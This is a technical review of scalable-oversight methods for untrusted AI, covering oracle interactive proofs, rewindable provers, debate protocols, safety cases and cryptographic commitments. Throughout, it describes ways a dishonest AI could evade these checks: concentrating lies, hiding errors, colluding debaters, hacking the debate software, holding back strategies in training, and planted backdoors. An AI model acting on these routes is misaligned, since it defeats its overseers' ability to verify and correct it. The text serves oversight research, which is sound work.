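| Computation | Soundness | Questions the verifier asks the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance | Statistical | 1/ε | *D* |
| Robust, *d* stages of questions | Statistical | *d*/ε | *d* × *D* |
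| Robust, any number of stages | Computational | 1/ε | Constant |
| Any, if a low-degree polynomial gives the oracle's answers | Computational | 1 | Logarithm of the input length |

The two statistical protocols are safe against provers of any capability. The computational protocols make the prover commit to its record using cryptography that an unbounded prover could break. The protocol in the last row drops robustness but lets both parties query the oracle at the extra points between real questions. This could work if the oracle is a database converted into a polynomial, but not if it is a person.

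Statistical soundness adds to the verifier's running time. With ℓ oracle questions fixed in advance and an input of length *n*, that time is roughly εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*. The first term grows with ε, so a very robust computation needs few human judgments but a lot of machine time. For example, with a million questions, a depth of 100 and ε = 0.1, the verifier needs about 10 judgments but 10 million steps. It can reduce the number of steps by treating the computation as less robust than it is. With ε = 0.0001, it needs about 10,000 judgments, and the first two terms add up to only 20,000 steps. These figures again ignore constants and logarithmic factors, which may be large.

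The robustness requirement is the bigger drawback, since it excludes tasks like the search for a single backdoor. Chen and colleagues reply that people make mistakes anyway, so an output that depends on one person's answer means little. They suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust.

Repetition alone doesn't solve the problem, though. Suppose the output depends on one of 100 questions, and 11 people answer each. Six false answers can reverse the majority on that question, so the computation tolerates only five out of 1,100, or 0.45%. The verifier would then need about 220 checks, more than it would take to ask each of the 100 questions once. Repetition protects against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover can put all its lies on the same question. Chen and colleagues leave open which tasks redundancy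 can make robust.

Their definition is also demanding because it covers every possible input. A majority vote over reviewers fails it, since some document will split them almost evenly. Guan and colleagues require robustness only for the input being judged, so their theorem covers documents on which a clear majority of reviewers agree.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues remove most of the verifier's work by rewinding the prover to a saved state between questions.

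In this protocol, the prover runs the computation, records the result of every step and every oracle answer, and encodes the record with an error-correcting code. The code spreads each entry over the whole string, so encodings of different records differ in a large share of positions. The verifier reads a few positions to check that the string is close to the encoding of a valid record, one that leads from the recorded oracle answers to the claimed output. It then picks some oracle questions at random, recovers the recorded answers with the prover's help, and compares them with the oracle's own answers.

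The string can be longer than the computation, so the verifier asks for one symbol at a time instead of receiving it all. Without rewinding, a dishonest prover could choose each symbol to fit the earlier questions. To prevent this, the verifier restores the prover before every question to its state just after it fixed the string. The prover's reply can then depend only on that state and the position asked about, so it has exactly one reply for each position. Together these replies form a complete string that was settled before the verifier chose what to read. The prover is in effect committed to that string, even if it never wrote it down. It can do no better than a prover that sends the whole string at the start, so the same error bound applies.

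The theorem applies to a computation with *n* input bits, *m* output bits and *S* steps, on any input for which it is ε-robust, provided that the oracle questions are short. The verifier first reads the description of the computation once, which takes time roughly proportional to *n* + *m* + *S*, and can reuse this work for every later input. After that, leaving out logarithmic factors:

- An honest prover always convinces the verifier, and its running time is proportional to the size of the computation.
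- A dishonest prover, even an unbounded one, gets a wrong output accepted with probability at most 1/3.
- The verifier's running time is about *n* + *m* + 1/ε, and it asks the oracle about 1/ε questions.

The 1/3 is the sum of three risks. The verifier may accept a string that isn't close to any valid encoding (at most 1/12), recover a wrong entry from a valid one (at most 1/12), or miss every false oracle answer in its sample (at most 1/6). Thirteen runs, each starting from the prover's original state, bring the total risk below one in a million. The term εℓ*D* from Chen and colleagues' protocols is gone, so the verifier no longer needs extra machine time for robustness.

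All this depends on the prover keeping no memory outside the saved state. Even a clock could let the prover estimate how many questions have come before, and so could a message to another program that the verifier doesn't rewind. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the snapshot has to include the source of randomness.

Guan and colleagues prove that rewindable proofs can establish the same claims as proofs with several provers who can't communicate, like suspects questioned in separate rooms. Rewinding also replaces the cryptography that deployed proof systems use to commit the prover. When Guan and colleagues converted one such system, Flock, to use rewinding, its prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast.

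### A test on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tried the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that predicts the digit from only six pixels of an image, with 59.4% accuracy. The computation ran the classifier on many random selections of six pixels from one image and reported whether most of its predictions matched a given digit. The number of oracle questions ranged from 256 to 2^26 (about 67 million).

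The verifier made about 76 oracle queries at every size, with medians between 74 and 80. The number hardly changes because it depends on robustness, which stayed at about 0.31. If more than 31% of the answers must be false, each random check misses the false answers with probability below 0.69, and about 77 checks reduce the chance that all of them miss to 2^−41. At the largest size, the verifier made 840,000 times fewer queries than the full computation.

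The savings in time were smaller. The verifier was faster than running the computation directly only above about seven million questions, and at the largest size it took 12% as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation. But looking up a classifier answer took almost no time in this test, so the comparison would favour the protocol much more if each answer required a large model or a human expert.

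The test shows that the protocol runs at this scale, but not that the task required it. As Guan and colleagues point out, the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many guesses itself. The protocol is useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the test computations did neither. They also selected 50 images on which the classifier's votes were clear enough, so the test doesn't show how often realistic tasks are robust.

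Completeness would also be harder to achieve in real oversight. The theorem lets an honest prover consult the oracle as often as it likes, but if the oracle is a human expert, the prover would have to predict most of the expert's answers. A model that predicts 99% of them correctly would get at least one wrong in 76 random checks about 53% of the time, and the verifier would reject its work. A practical version would probably have to tolerate a few mismatches.

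### Copying a judgment that nobody can write down

In all these protocols, the verifier knows a procedure that would give the right answer if someone had time to follow it, even if some of the steps are "ask the expert". Chen and colleagues list tasks without such a procedure as an open problem.

*Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* studies a case in which the overseer has only examples of good judgment. The overseer wants a fast model *f* that imitates *g*, a slow but trusted source of judgments such as a group of experts. An untrusted AI with unlimited computing power builds *f*. On one randomly drawn input, it would be catastrophic for *f* to differ from *g*. The AI may know which input this is, but the overseer doesn't. Before deployment, the overseer can consult *g*, inspect *f* and question the AI. After deployment, the overseer can no longer consult *g* and must decide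 for each input whether to flag *f*'s output as suspect.

The theorem covers any *g* that a polynomial-size circuit can compute. The person almost certainly flags the dangerous input if *f* is wrong on it, and flags few inputs if the AI is honest and *f* is a perfect copy.

The person first collects *g*'s answers to many random inputs. Many circuits will match all of these answers, but with enough examples each one agrees with *g* on, say, 99.9% of inputs. So on all but 0.3% of inputs, at least two thirds of the matching circuits agree with *g*. For each new input, the AI has to prove interactively that at least two thirds of the matching circuits give the same output as *f*. If *f* is wrong on the dangerous input, at most a third of the circuits agree with *f* there, unless the input is among the 0.3%. The AI then has only a small chance of convincing the person, who flags the input if the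 proof fails.

IP = PSPACE applies here even though *g* is a black box, because the examples are fixed data once the person has collected them. Claims about which circuits match them are then purely mathematical and no longer involve the experts.

The number of examples can be enormous. If describing *g* takes a million bits, the usual counting argument requires about 700 million examples for 99.9% agreement. *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* suggests that a modest standard such as "act acceptably" might have a much shorter description than human values as a whole. The AI also has to supply a proof for every input after deployment, and producing one may take far more computation than any real system has. The most serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the dangerous input is random. An AI that could choose where to hide its error would look for an input among the unlucky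 0.3%, where the theorem gives no protection.

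## What does debate between AI systems assume about the debaters?

A single prover has no efficient way to show that a million lines of code contain no backdoor, but a second prover competing against it can point to the backdoor if there is one. Debate uses this idea by having two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. Its strongest guarantees hold no matter how much a dishonest debater can compute, but they assume that the other debater argues for the truth and is capable enough to refute the lie.

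### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents see a question, each give an answer, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains the other loses.

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. The judge doesn't want to count them. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range, Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice splits that count in turn.

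| Disputed range | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts for the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Alice ends up claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge rejects this because 15 = 3 × 5. Her two counts must always add up to the number she is defending, so if that number is wrong, at least one count is too. About 30 rounds are enough for a billion numbers.

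The same approach works for any question of the form "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a move such that …". Alice chooses the moves, Bob chooses the replies, and the judge looks only at the final position. Alice has a winning strategy if the answer is yes, and otherwise Bob does. Two debaters with unlimited computing power can therefore let a polynomial-time judge decide any question in PSPACE. This still holds if judging the final position means asking a person, because the protocol never depends on the person's answer to a meaningless question, such as one about clause (10, 7, 4) of a contract.

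The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation made of two-input logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate she got wrong. With about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more for that gate's inputs and output.

All these results assume that the honest debater plays perfectly. In the prime example, Bob has to know which half is wrong, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. Chen and colleagues say debate makes three assumptions that may not be realistic: the debaters have the right incentives, they are equally able, and one of them is truthful. Irving and colleagues accept that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to lie in ways he can't refute. They suggest training one model to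 play both sides, which makes the debaters equally strong. Their hope that one side will be truthful depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can settle whether this is true in a given setting.

In their own experiment, the judge was a classifier that identified digits from six pixels, like the one in Guan and colleagues' test. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the dishonest player didn't have to name a digit in advance. Neither player could lie about a pixel's value, so the result shows how debate can help a judge who sees less than the debaters, but not whether it can help one who reasons less well.

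### When nobody can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics questions in front of human judges. They found rules that countered several dishonest tactics. For example, to stop debaters from shifting the meaning of an earlier statement, one rule saved a copy of the debater who made it, so that the opponent could question the copy later. But they had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know that some step is wrong but neither can find it.

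In an example from factoring, Alice claims that a 2,048-bit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors, up to the square root, into ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows that one of these assertions is false. But he would have to factor the number to know which, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. If he narrows the ranges by guessing at random until one candidate is left, his chance of finding the factor is less than one in 10^300.

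Bob, the honest debater, would win easily if he had unlimited computing power. The theorem of Irving and colleagues fails here because he is too weak, even though the dishonest debater is no stronger. Most guarantees in this field get harder to achieve as AI systems become more capable, but this one requires the honest debater to be very capable.

A judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, and Barnes and Christiano don't expect factoring itself to cause trouble. But in the physics debates, they could not see how a judge would tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, and a single mistake could also invalidate them. A judge checking steps would find all of them correct in an honest argument and almost all of them correct in an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can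 trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power.

### Giving both debaters the same instructions

Computer scientists had already studied a setting in which the honest party can always find the flaw. In refereed delegation of computation, a client with little computing power sends the same program to several servers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) cites 2013 work on this by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum. The client gets the right result as long as at least one server is honest. If two servers report different results, the client can compare their records at the halfway point, then keep halving the part where they diverge until it reaches a single step that it can run itself.

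This is a much better threshold than "fewer than a third" or "fewer than half", because the client checks the disputed step instead of counting votes. The honest server only has to run the program once and compare its record with its opponent's. In the factoring debate, Alice chose the structure of the argument, so Bob had no record of his own to compare with hers.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) brings debate closer to this setting. In the simplest version, both debaters receive the same instructions, some of which call for human judgments. Alice follows them and writes down every step, and Bob points to a step that is wrong. If the instructions take *T* steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about *T* log *T* and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The human judge answers a constant number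 of questions, however large *T* is. For a long contract, the judge might have to read only a few sentences.

The debaters can also propose their own solution and argue for it, but they have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Alice could still claim that the number is prime, but she would have to write out a check of every candidate factor, which is impossible. The drawback is that honest debaters can't take shortcuts either. An expert may be right for reasons that would take millions of steps to spell out, or that nobody knows how to spell out.

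The theorem also assumes that both debaters can predict human judgments accurately, since they can't consult a person at every step. Human judgment is partly random, which gives a dishonest debater another way to cheat. Irving and colleagues noted that if every step of a simulation involves chance, Alice can pick outcomes that each look plausible but together are extremely unlikely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended their guarantee to random judgments under further assumptions and formalised the main theorem for this case in Lean.

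### Arguments that survive small errors

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to debates in which Alice breaks up the problem as she likes. Bob now states how probable each of her sub-claims is, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice earns a reward only if she can identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low.

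Suppose Alice's argument has ten sub-claims, one of them is false, and nobody can tell which. In the original game, Bob has to guess, and he finds the false one only 10% of the time. Here he gives each sub-claim a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Bob can still say the whole argument fails, because he is certain one of the ten is false.

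But Bob could treat a correct argument the same way. If all ten sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, giving each a probability of 90% makes the argument look worthless. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the sub-claims have little effect on the conclusion. An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of its authors found and fixed the error. Stability affects only whether the protocol is useful, because Bob can still win on average against a false argument that is unstable.

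Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, and the bound on the extra amount grows very fast with the number of sub-claims at each step. With ten sub-claims, the bound includes a factor of about a billion, so Alice has to use only a few.

Li and colleagues have a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks one sub-claim at random, according to a fixed rule, and the debate continues with it.

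Suppose Alice claims that a majority of the 99 papers in a field support some assumption, and she lists 66 that do. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 listings are lies. Checking one at random catches a lie with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. In a large field where she lists two thirds of the papers, the lies must cover at least one sixth of the field, so the probability is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. If she lists only 50 of the 99, one lie is enough to create a false majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets him reject such an argument without checking any papers.

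The parameter *ρ* measures this sensitivity. It is 4 in the two-thirds example and 50 in the other. Li and colleagues show that for any way of combining sub-claims, there is a sampling rule that picks a false one with probability at least 1/*ρ*. Checking a paper may itself require splitting it into sub-claims. If this happens *d* times in a row before the human judge can decide, a false claim loses with probability at least

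1/*ρ*^*d*

in each debate. With three levels of 99 sub-claims and *ρ* = 4, that is 1/64. Running 293 debates catches the lie with probability 99%, and each debate needs one human judgment. Checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 judgments. But the cost still rises quickly with depth, since at ten levels a single debate catches the lie only about once in a million times.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can consult human judgment only by asking questions. Even if an honest Bob helps the judge, the two of them need a number of answers proportional to *ρ*^*d* if the questions at the bottom of the argument are all different. To be right 99% of the time in the example, they need at least 63 answers. Doing better would require knowing something about how human judgment works inside, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that the algebraic methods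 of ordinary interactive proofs could be adapted to people.

An honest Alice has to predict human judgments almost perfectly, as in Guan and colleagues' protocol. If she is right 99% of the time, she has about a 5% chance of surviving 293 debates.

### A strategy that works against every opponent

The prover-estimator guarantee says that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has some strategy that does well against it. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first and the other responds. In Li and colleagues' protocol, one fixed strategy for Bob works against every Alice. Game theorists call a strategy dominant if it is best whatever the opponent does. Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference, because every move has a reply that beats it but no move beats all the others.

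A dominant-strategy guarantee is stronger for oversight because nobody knows in advance how the monitored agent will behave. The proof for prover-estimator debate constructs Bob by running Alice many times, so a Bob who matches one version of Alice may fail against another. Its guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so a false answer to a rare question can succeed. Li and colleagues' bound applies to each question separately.

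| Protocol | Limit on a dishonest Alice | What an honest Bob needs | What an honest Alice can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | None | Unlimited computing power | Answers to any PSPACE question |
| Doubly-efficient debate | None | Slightly more time than solving the problem takes | Conclusions with a fully written-out argument |
| Prover-estimator debate | Somewhat less computing power than Bob | Access to Alice's strategy | Conclusions with a stable argument |
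| Li and colleagues' protocol | None | A fixed sampling rule | Conclusions with a stable argument |

In the last protocol, Bob only has to work out how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims and draw random numbers, without knowing which sub-claims are false. An ordinary program could do this for simple rules such as a majority vote, in which case the overseer would not need a second AI system. The protocol becomes a spot check on a branching argument. Like other spot checks, it requires Alice to commit to her answers before she learns which one Bob will pick.

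### Debaters that share a goal

The other protocols need an intelligent Bob, and their guarantees don't cover the case where he is dishonest too. If both debaters want the judge to accept a false answer, Alice gives it and Bob raises no objection. The judge sees an undisputed claim and is no better off than with one untrusted system. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes replacing debate with a form of mediation but concedes that both methods are similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model.

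Zero-sum rewards are supposed to prevent collusion, since each debater gains by exposing the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but warned that the two could then coordinate on lies that sound consistent. Zero-sum rewards work only on a debater that cares about winning, however. One that cares more about getting a harmful plan approved may be willing to lose debates for it. Irving and colleagues also describe how a debater could break into the software that runs the debate and make both sides win forever. The other debater could win by reporting the attempt, if it still wanted to win by the original rules.

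Training one model to play both sides makes this problem worse. It gives the debaters equal ability, but if one copy has a hidden goal, the other probably has it too. They are also likely to share blind spots, as the panels of AI judges did. Using two different models makes a common goal less likely but may leave one debater weaker than the other. The assumption of equal ability is therefore hard to meet together with the assumption of an independent, truthful opponent. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that even honest debaters may disclose information that should stay private.

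### From a game to a trained system

A theorem about a game shows which strategies win, but developers also have to train a model to play them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI research agent inside an AI company that might sabotage the company's research, and it makes four claims:

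1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Training continues during deployment and keeps the error rate from rising.
4. The setting can tolerate that error rate.

The safety argument sketched by Buhl and colleagues assumes that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough and that the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments, for which it relies on prover-estimator debate and its stability condition. It also needs what they call exploration guarantees, because a model might avoid trying certain strategies during training, such as a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about, so that training never reinforces them. One proposed test is to hold one debater, Alice, fixed and train the other, Bob, further against her. If her reward barely falls, she was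 probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues say that they don't yet know how to obtain robust guarantees of this kind, and that nobody can currently make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

They also assume that the system is not extremely superhuman, partly because the agent must not be able to cause serious harm with a few errors. Using debate in deployment therefore requires a limit on capability, even though some of the theorems need no such limit on a dishonest debater.

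Earlier theory mostly assumed that debaters know how the judge will rule on any transcript. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn this from one verdict per question, without ever being told the correct answer. In one constructed example, competing debaters can get half of all questions wrong, however long they train, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

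The result shows that competition can slow learning even when neither debater has a hidden goal. But it doesn't establish that cooperation is safe against a dishonest agent, because the cooperating debaters in the model share the goal of giving correct answers, which rules out collusion by assumption.

The second result concerns the assumption that human input is good. Suppose the best cooperating debaters would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues show that if the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, in some cases every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes plus a slower-growing term. A judge who is wrong 1% of the time could therefore train debaters who are wrong much more often.

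## What happens to guarantees that rest on problems being hard?

Debate needs a second model that argues for the truth, but cryptography lets an overseer work with a single untrusted prover. The prover must commit to its whole argument before the overseer chooses which parts to check. This guarantee is computationally sound, which means it covers only provers that can't solve certain problems assumed to be hard. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. In 2026, AI systems refuted several famous conjectures about hardness and found a serious weakness in a proposed signature scheme.

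### Committing to a long proof

A prover can write some proofs so that a verifier who reads a few random entries will probably notice if the claim is false. This works only if the entries are fixed before the verifier chooses which ones to read. But a proof may have a billion entries, which is too many to send. Kilian solved this in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments* (1992) with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, typically of 256 bits. Two different inputs with the same fingerprint are called a collision. Collisions must exist, because there are more inputs than fingerprints, but nobody knows a feasible way to find one for the hash functions now in use.

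Suppose the proof has eight entries. The prover hashes each entry, then hashes the eight fingerprints in pairs to get four, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two to get a single fingerprint called the root. The exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a large family, so that the prover can't use collisions it found earlier.
2. The prover builds the tree of fingerprints and sends only the root.
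3. The verifier asks for a few random entries, say entry 3 and one other.
4. The prover sends entry 3 and the three fingerprints that link it to the root. These are the fingerprint of entry 4, the one that covers entries 1 and 2, and the one that covers entries 5 to 8. It does the same for the other entry.
5. The verifier hashes its way up from each entry and rejects unless it arrives at the root it already has. It then checks the entries themselves.

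With a billion entries the tree has 30 levels, so each opened entry comes with 30 fingerprints, or 960 bytes.

If the claim is false, the prover wants entry 3 to be 0 when the verifier also asks for entry 6, and 1 when it also asks for entry 7, because no single value would pass both checks. It therefore needs two versions of entry 3 that lead to the same root. Comparing the two paths level by level from the root down would then reveal a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same fingerprint, because the paths share a root but end in different entries. A prover that can't find collisions therefore can't change its answers.

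Sending a root doesn't commit a prover that can find suitable collisions. It can wait for the questions and then make up entries to fit them, much as an agent can defeat a spot check if it can change its answers after the sample is drawn.

Finding a collision in a 256-bit hash function by trial and error takes about 2^128 attempts. At a billion billion attempts per second, that would take roughly ten trillion years. But attackers can exploit the structure of a particular function, as cryptographers did in 2004 when they found collisions in MD5, a hash function then in wide use.

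In *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000), Micali removed the conversation by having the prover compute the verifier's questions from the root with a hash function. The prover can then send everything in one message, which anyone can check at any time. But a dishonest prover can retry in private, changing a trivial detail of the proof until the questions happen to miss its errors. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2^−40, about a trillion attempts are enough. Guan and colleagues point out that Flock, a proof system of this type, therefore aims to make cheating require about 2^128 units of work. In a live exchange, the verifier sees every failed attempt, so a 2^−40 chance of successful cheating is small enough.

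### What AI systems solved in 2026

Theorists would prefer to prove that collisions are hard to find, but such a proof is far out of reach. A collision is easy to check once found, so the search belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A proof that the search is hard would therefore show that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, which would settle the open P versus NP question. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) notes that nobody has even shown that any problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the size of the input.

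Instead, researchers adopt conjectures about hardness and work out what follows from them. The table lists the conjectures that AI systems overturned or weakened in 2026 and omits smaller factors in the running times.

| Task | Time thought necessary | Time now sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with *n* variables | 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* > 0 | 2^(*Cn* log log *n* / √(log *n*)) for some constant *C* |
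| 3SUM with *n* numbers | *n*^2 | *n*^1.9992 |
| Shortest paths between all pairs of *n* places | *n*^3 | *n*^2.9995 |
| Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves | Exponential | Subexponential |
| Breaking HAWK at *k* bits of security | 2^*k* | About 2^(*k*/2) |

**3-SAT** is the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* on/off variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which mentions at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation with a computer-checked proof in October 2026, and Anthropic soon posted its own. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the refutation also disproves a stronger version of the hypothesis. A simpler argument existed by late November,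 and Cook describes it in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

The new algorithm is subexponential but still far from polynomial. In its exponent, *n* is divided by a quantity that grows without limit, but extremely slowly. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to a weaker hypothesis from 1990. In one form, the hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(*n*^0.99), or with any other fixed power of *n* below 1 in the exponent. The new algorithm doesn't contradict this, and many results that relied on ETH still hold under this hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents.

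The proof also doesn't show that the algorithm helps with any real formula. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, worked out how large a formula has to be before the proven running time beats trying every setting. If the constant *C* were 3, the formula would need about 10^126 variables, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. They also traced the actual constants for formulas with a limited number of conditions per variable, and found that the combined number of variables and conditions would be so large that writing it down would take more than a billion binary digits. A search for a hash collision can be expressed as a 3-SAT formula far smaller than these, so the refutation gives a dishonest prover no known advantage.

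**3SUM and shortest paths.** 3SUM asks whether three numbers in a list add up to zero. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted the standard conjectures that 3SUM takes roughly *n*^2 time and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) roughly *n*^3. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. Researchers had used these conjectures to argue that many other algorithms were as fast as possible, and those arguments lose their support. The gain in speed is tiny. For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM bound of *n*^1.9992 is less than 2% below *n*^2. Both problems already had polynomial-time algorithms, so standard cryptography never depended on them.

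Some related conjectures have not been refuted. One concerns the task of taking two lists of vectors made up of 0s and 1s and finding a vector from each that have no 1 in the same position. The conjecture is that this takes about as long as comparing every pair. Chukhin notes that nobody has refuted it, although the stronger version of ETH is no longer a reason to believe it.

Many digital signatures rely on the difficulty of a problem about points on an elliptic curve. These points can be added together, and the problem is to work out from the result how many times a given point was added to itself. Guan and colleagues report that on 28 October, Akshima, Bacho and colleagues used the new 3-SAT algorithms to do this in subexponential time. A subexponential attack need not make a system useless. RSA, an older kind of public-key cryptography, has faced one for decades, and its users have responded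 with longer keys.

There may also be a more practical attack. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has announced "recent discoveries" that weaken some systems in use, which Wang identifies as elliptic-curve systems. The agency advised users to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack was still a rumour on 5 December, when Cook (2026) discussed it in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*. Wang also mentions a separate quantum attack on lattice problems, the basis of one leading post-quantum system, but calls it "galactic", a term for algorithms that outperform alternatives only on impractically large inputs.

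Hash trees don't use elliptic curves, so none of this breaks Kilian's commitment. But it matters for overseers who rely on signed messages to reach agreement when some overseers lie, because many signature schemes use these curves.

**HAWK** was a candidate for a US standard for post-quantum signatures. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. A key meant to take 2^128 steps to break would take about 2^64. The attack still takes exponential time, and longer keys could restore the lost security, but they would reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Nobody had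 deployed it, so no working system failed.

The HAWK attack combined techniques that specialists already knew, yet experts had missed it in two years of review. A second result that Anthropic published at the same time, on the widely used cipher AES, was much less impressive. It slightly improved on a 2013 attack against a weakened version with 7 rounds of scrambling, where the real cipher has at least 10, and even that attack needs far too much computation to run. Public-key systems need problems with a neat mathematical structure, which attackers can try to exploit, whereas ciphers and hash functions can be deliberately messy. A hash tree is therefore probably one of the safer choices in cryptography, though this judgment rests on experience rather than a theorem.

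### A limit that can move unnoticed

A computational guarantee holds only until the agent solves the problem it rests on. People believe that a problem is hard mainly because many experts have tried it and none has published a solution, but an agent that finds a solution doesn't have to publish it. Wang suspects that the NSA had known about the weakness in elliptic curves since 2015. This is speculation, but if it is right, users kept trusting those curves for about eleven years while at least one organisation could break them. A company that oversees its own strongest model could be in a similar position, because that model may be better at finding attacks than anyone who has reviewed the cryptography. The HAWK attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing.

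Overseers can lower the risk by requiring the prover to build two trees with unrelated hash functions, so that changing an answer means finding collisions in both. A deadline also helps if the exchange is live and the verifier picks the hash function at the start. A prover with one hour to answer has only that hour to find a collision for the chosen function, and an attack discovered a year later comes too late to help it. One-message proofs lack this protection, since anyone who learns of a new attack can use it to forge a proof later.

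### When hardness protects the agent

Hard problems can also work against the overseer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can leave a backdoor in it that no efficient test will detect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that, under cryptographic assumptions, some language models have no efficient filter that can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

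Both theorems show that such models can exist, but neither shows that ordinary training produces them. They do mean that no overseer with limited computing power can guarantee that testing the model will find every backdoor, or that a filter will stop every harmful prompt while letting the harmless ones through. The overseer can still refuse anything it can't confirm is safe. The theorems don't affect an execution monitor that can recognise the harmful action itself, since it doesn't need to determine whether a backdoor caused the action.

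The hardness assumptions therefore help the overseer only when they limit the agent, and hurt when they limit the overseer itself. In the factoring debate, for example, the difficulty of factoring protected the dishonest debater. An agent much stronger than its overseer might be able to escape its commitments while the overseer still couldn't detect a backdoor. A published breakthrough would undermine both the guarantees and the theorems against oversight, but an overseer could use it only with enough computing power to run the new algorithm.

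### What it costs to do without cryptography

Guan and colleagues cite the refutation of ETH and the elliptic-curve algorithm as reasons to doubt that cryptographic assumptions are a prudent basis for overseeing AI. Their rewindable proofs do not rely on such assumptions.

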